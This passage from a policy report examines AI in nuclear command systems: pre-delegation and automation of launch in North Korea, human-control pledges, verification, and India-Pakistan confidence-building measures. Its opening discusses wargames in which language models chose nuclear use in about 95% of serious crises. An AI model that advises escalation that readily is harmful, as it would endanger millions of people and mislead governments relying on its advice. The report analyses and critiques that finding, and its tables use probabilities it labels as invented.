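Payne's results should worry any government that plans to take a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis, but they are poor predictions of what human leaders would do. If leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of serious crises, the chance of avoiding nuclear use in five of them would be about one in three million. The world has avoided it in at least that many since 1962. The comparison is rough, because Payne's games were built to put the players under heavy pressure and most real crises stop much earlier.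 But there are other reasons to doubt the results as predictions: the sample was only 21 games among three models, and a deadline alone changed how one of them played.

Analysts who read the models' written reasoning may still notice a possible misunderstanding they had missed, which they can then look for in real evidence. Running the models more times would not show how likely that misunderstanding is in Pyongyang.

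### What would settle more of the question

The best evidence would be something likely if Kim had arranged for others to launch without him and unlikely if he had not. Each row of the table starts from even odds that he had. The probabilities are invented, but they show how much more such evidence could shift an estimate than another speech could.

| Observation | Chance if others can launch without Kim | Chance if only Kim can order a launch | Resulting probability that others can launch |
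|---|---|---|---|
| Another public threat of automatic retaliation | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A second command centre with its own links to missile units | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Warheads kept for months with front-line rocket units | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| An intercepted drill in which a unit simulates launch after losing contact with Pyongyang | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Warheads still in separate storage well into a crisis | 10% | 60% | 14% |

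Intelligence agencies may be able to detect some of these signs. Smith and Bernstein recommend watching the specialised units that would handle nuclear weapons, because these units probably train regularly. If warheads and missiles belong to separate organisations, bringing them together should give the earliest and clearest warning of a launch.

Reports of the second command centre and the intercepted drill would together raise the probability from 50% to 97% if they came from independent sources. They would justify much less confidence if both came from one informant, or if North Korea had staged the drill for foreign listeners. Neither report would show whether a person or a machine would give the final order. Analysts would need evidence of sensors connected directly to launch transmitters, or of technicians testing that connection with no officer involved.

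An intelligence agency might have to break into North Korea's command network to listen to a drill. Breaking in would be dangerous in a crisis, so the safest time to do it is peacetime. But if Kim plans to share his authority over nuclear weapons only once a war begins, there may be nothing to find before then.

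## Promises of human control and other limits

No nuclear-armed state lets foreigners inspect its launch arrangements, so governments worried about AI in nuclear command have mostly asked for promises, usually to keep nuclear weapons under "human control". The meaning of that promise depends on which decisions a person must make: whether to fire, whether an attack has begun, or what to hit.

| What a person must decide | What a state that fears decapitation could still do | What an opponent searching for its launchers could still do |
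|---|---|---|
| The launch order | Pre-delegate the decision to officers | Search, track and strike without restriction |
| Whether a warning is real | Fire after an officer has confirmed a false alarm | The same, since its search is not a warning system |
| Which targets to hit | Fire at targets its leaders chose years earlier | Let AI propose launchers, if an officer approves each strike |

A promise of human control over the launch order also has to specify when the person decides. If Kim Jong Un switched on an automated system in a crisis and died an hour later, a launch by that system could still count as his decision. Requiring a decision at the moment of launch would rule this out, but it would still allow pre-delegation, in which a ruler gives officers advance authority to fire. It might even encourage pre-delegation, since a ruler who gave up automation would have one fewer way to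 retaliate after his death. Pre-delegation would still be an improvement on automation, because an officer can doubt a false alarm.

Human control of warning takes time. An Indian ballistic missile could reach Pakistan's military headquarters in roughly three minutes, so a rule that officers must check every alarm for two minutes would leave about one minute to act. Pakistan can accept that delay in peacetime, when it stores its warheads apart from its missiles and could not fire within minutes anyway. In a war, with warheads already in the field, the same rule would be much harder to keep. Officers also need a second source of information to check the alarm against, and North Korea has few such sources.

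Human control of targeting can become a formality when officers must approve many targets quickly. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. One officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each.

Promises of human control do not restrict the use of AI to track an opponent's nuclear forces. South Korea could keep all three promises, with analysts checking what the software flags, officers approving each conventional strike and the president deciding when to attack, and still find every North Korean launcher. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, calls the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising and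 warns that it could increase the incentive for pre-emptive strikes.

### Who has promised what

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper, undertaking to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond the launch order to warning and intelligence. But Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. An early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

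In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. This narrower statement covers the launch order but not warning or targeting.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Such operations would include a conventional attack on missile launchers. But an officer who approves a list of targets is "involved", so the understanding would not prevent an AI-assisted disarming strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge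 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

North Korea, Pakistan and India have not joined any of these statements. Their clearest public positions come from United Nations votes. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to pass resolution 80/23, which demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that North Korea voted against it and that India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is not legally binding and does not define human control.

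Pakistan objected that the resolution covered only command systems, when AI creates nuclear risks elsewhere too. The objection is reasonable, since Pakistan's main worry is Indian surveillance of its launchers. Pakistan also argued that the resolution ignored differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. India has expressed some support for the principle of human control. According to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), India agreed with the resolution, in its 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions.

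North Korea's vote is weak evidence that it wants to automate launch. The United States, Britain and France also voted against the resolution, although they had made a similar promise three years earlier. They objected that it left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. North Korea also has its own reason to avoid a clear promise. Its 2022 law threatens an "automatic" nuclear strike, and the threat may be more frightening if nobody knows whether a person could stop it.

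The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. According to United Nations records, North Korea and the United States were among the opponents, while India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation called the resolution a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

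On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine such states had boycotted the conference, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

### Whether anyone could check

The same sensors, computers and transmitters can support either a human launch decision or an automated one, and a technician could change the software after inspectors had left. Sethi proposes an air gap, a physical separation between the early-warning and launch-command networks, so that a warning could lead to a launch only if a person carried the message across. Inspectors could confirm the gap at one site but might miss a cable at another. Even without inspections, North Korea could adopt an air gap to protect itself from a launch caused by a fault.

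Promises about warning and targeting are harder to check, even for the government that makes them. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). AI has entered early warning and reconnaissance so gradually that Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, finds it "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", as quoted in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Shanahan warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped their intelligence, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

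Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements. It argues that militaries adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, which gives negotiators time, and that commercial testing standards are already partly public. This argument supports an agreement between the United States and China better than one with North Korea, which would have to reveal what software it uses before anyone could apply a standard to that software.

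### Restraint in attacking missiles and leaders

The United States and South Korea could promise not to attack North Korea's nuclear missiles or its leaders unless it used nuclear weapons first. Even a promise Kim doubts could keep him from firing first in a crisis. Suppose he thinks there is a 55% chance of a disarming attack and would fire first at anything above 50%. If he thinks the promise has a one-in-five chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise come, his estimate falls to 44%, and he waits. If his estimate had started at 80%, it would fall only to 64%, and he would still fire.

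Nobody could verify such a promise, because a missile that can hit an artillery headquarters can also hit a launcher or a bunker. North Korea could see some related behaviour, such as its opponents' drone flights over its territory or public rehearsals of strikes on its leaders. Stopping either would be a visible concession, but easy to reverse.

South Korea has the strongest objection to ruling out disarming strikes, since it would give up its chance to destroy North Korean missiles before they reached its cities. The Carnegie Endowment's 2013 proposal to rule out such strikes covered only Russia and China, partly because disarming either country was not feasible. It is harder to argue that disarming North Korea is not feasible.

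Leadership targeting is easier to give up. Killing Kim early in a war might prevent a launch order, but it could also remove the only person able to stop the war. Critics reply that fear for his own life is what deters him. The allies could threaten to kill him only if he used nuclear weapons. But after the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Kim would have little reason to believe an American promise to spare him.

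India's no-first-use policy covers only nuclear weapons, so India could destroy Pakistani launchers with conventional missiles without breaking it. Pakistan therefore has reason to fear for its launchers even if it fully trusts India to keep the policy.

### Keeping nuclear and conventional forces apart

Giving nuclear forces their own bases, radars and communications, separate from those of conventional forces, would let an attacker fight a conventional war with less risk of hitting nuclear forces by mistake. Satellite images could verify some of this separation by showing where launchers and units are based, but they could not show which messages a cable carried.

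This clarity would make the weaker state's nuclear forces easier to destroy. If North Korea kept its nuclear-armed rocket launchers on separate, recognisable bases, its enemies could target them first, and the conventional launchers would no longer serve as decoys. North Korea would therefore have to trust its enemies' restraint before it agreed to separate the two kinds of launcher.

The stronger side can separate its nuclear and conventional forces at less risk. The United States could keep nuclear-capable aircraft away from Korea during a conventional crisis. But North Korea called a flight of B-1B bombers a nuclear drill years after the B-1B had lost its nuclear role, so the separation helps only if North Korea recognises it.

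Sethi also proposes banning cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and crisis communications. A ban would remove one cause of panic, but a victim might never discover a violation, or might blame the wrong country. Intelligence agencies would probably object, because breaking into those networks is one of the few ways to learn who can order a launch.

### Hotlines and notice of missile tests

A hotline can correct a mistake within minutes if both sides use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it until two days later. Pakistan complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. Verifying that someone answered a call is also much easier than knowing whether the caller is telling the truth. A government that expects a surprise attack may believe a reassuring call is meant to deceive it.

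Few governments object to hotlines in principle, but North Korea cuts them off during disputes, and it stopped answering South Korea's regular calls in April 2023. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Nuclear faultlines and South Korea's choices*, the Pakistani scholar Malik argues that such talks cannot replace a regional arrangement that includes South Korea. Asia's existing security forums either lack the membership or mandate to govern military AI in a crisis or are designed to avoid confrontation. Malik wants protocols that would still work when communications are failing and automated systems are already in use.

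Advance notice of missile tests is the easiest of these measures to verify, because radars and satellites can compare each launch with its announcement. More than 140 states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which they announce ballistic missile launches. India joined in 2016, but Pakistan and North Korea have not joined. If North Korea announced its tests, it would lose surprise, and its opponents could position ships and aircraft to study each one.

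Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached them. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase.

### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

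India and Pakistan have more of these agreements with each other than the two Koreas and the United States do. None was written with AI in mind, and each omits something that matters for vulnerable nuclear forces.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities, 1988 | Neither side attacks the other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every January | Mobile launchers, and missile bases that hold no nuclear material |
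| Military exercises, 1991 | Advance notice of large exercises near the border | Sudden movements in a crisis |
| Ballistic missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice | Cruise missiles such as the BrahMos |
| Nuclear weapons accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of an accident that risks fallout or nuclear war | Accidents with conventional missiles, unless they create such a risk |

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities since 1992, even in January 2002, when their armies were mobilised against each other. Neither can inspect the other's sites, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities may have had some effect in May 2025, when India denied hitting the suspected weapons store at the Kirana Hills, though India had good reason to avoid that site anyway.

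Extending the 1988 agreement to launchers would address their vulnerability directly. But Pakistan would have to reveal a launcher's location to put it on a protected list, and India could then track it from there. A ban on attacking any nuclear-capable launcher would not need a list, but India could not always tell which launchers the ban covered.

Pakistan has long wanted broader regional limits on weapons. In November 2025 a United Nations committee adopted four resolutions that Pakistan had sponsored, including two on regional disarmament and confidence-building that passed without a vote, according to Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions*. India resists limits designed around Pakistan alone because it also has to deter China.

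### Whether reassurance would embolden the weaker state

A government that no longer fears losing its nuclear weapons may feel freer to start smaller conflicts. South Korean and Indian critics of restraint can point to the 1999 Kargil war. India and Pakistan signed a memorandum in Lahore on reducing nuclear risks that February, and within months Indian forces discovered that Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line dividing Kashmir.

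The 1999 Kargil war suggests that having nuclear weapons can embolden a government, but not that making those weapons less vulnerable to attack would embolden it much further. Pakistan had tested its first nuclear weapons only in May 1998, and its force was small and probably very vulnerable. If vulnerability made states cautious, Pakistan should have been cautious then.

Rivals would also have to become much bolder to outweigh the benefit of restraint. Suppose two rivals fight two serious conflicts in 20 years, each with a 5% chance of becoming nuclear, for a total risk of just under 10%. If restraint cut the chance to 2% per conflict, they would have to fight more than five conflicts in the same period for the total risk to rise. But more frequent conflicts would do harm even if none became nuclear. South Korea might reasonably reject a policy that halved the risk of nuclear war but doubled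 the number of conventional attacks on its territory.

The objection that reassurances could protect Kim if he ordered a border raid applies mainly to promises not to attack his nuclear forces. A hotline or a notice of a missile test does not make North Korea's launchers harder to destroy, so it gives him little extra protection. Malik urges South Korea to lead regional talks on military AI and nuclear risk as an investment in its own security, "not as an accommodation to the DPRK". South Korea could also respond to a raid by striking the units that carried it out, without attacking the nuclear launchers.
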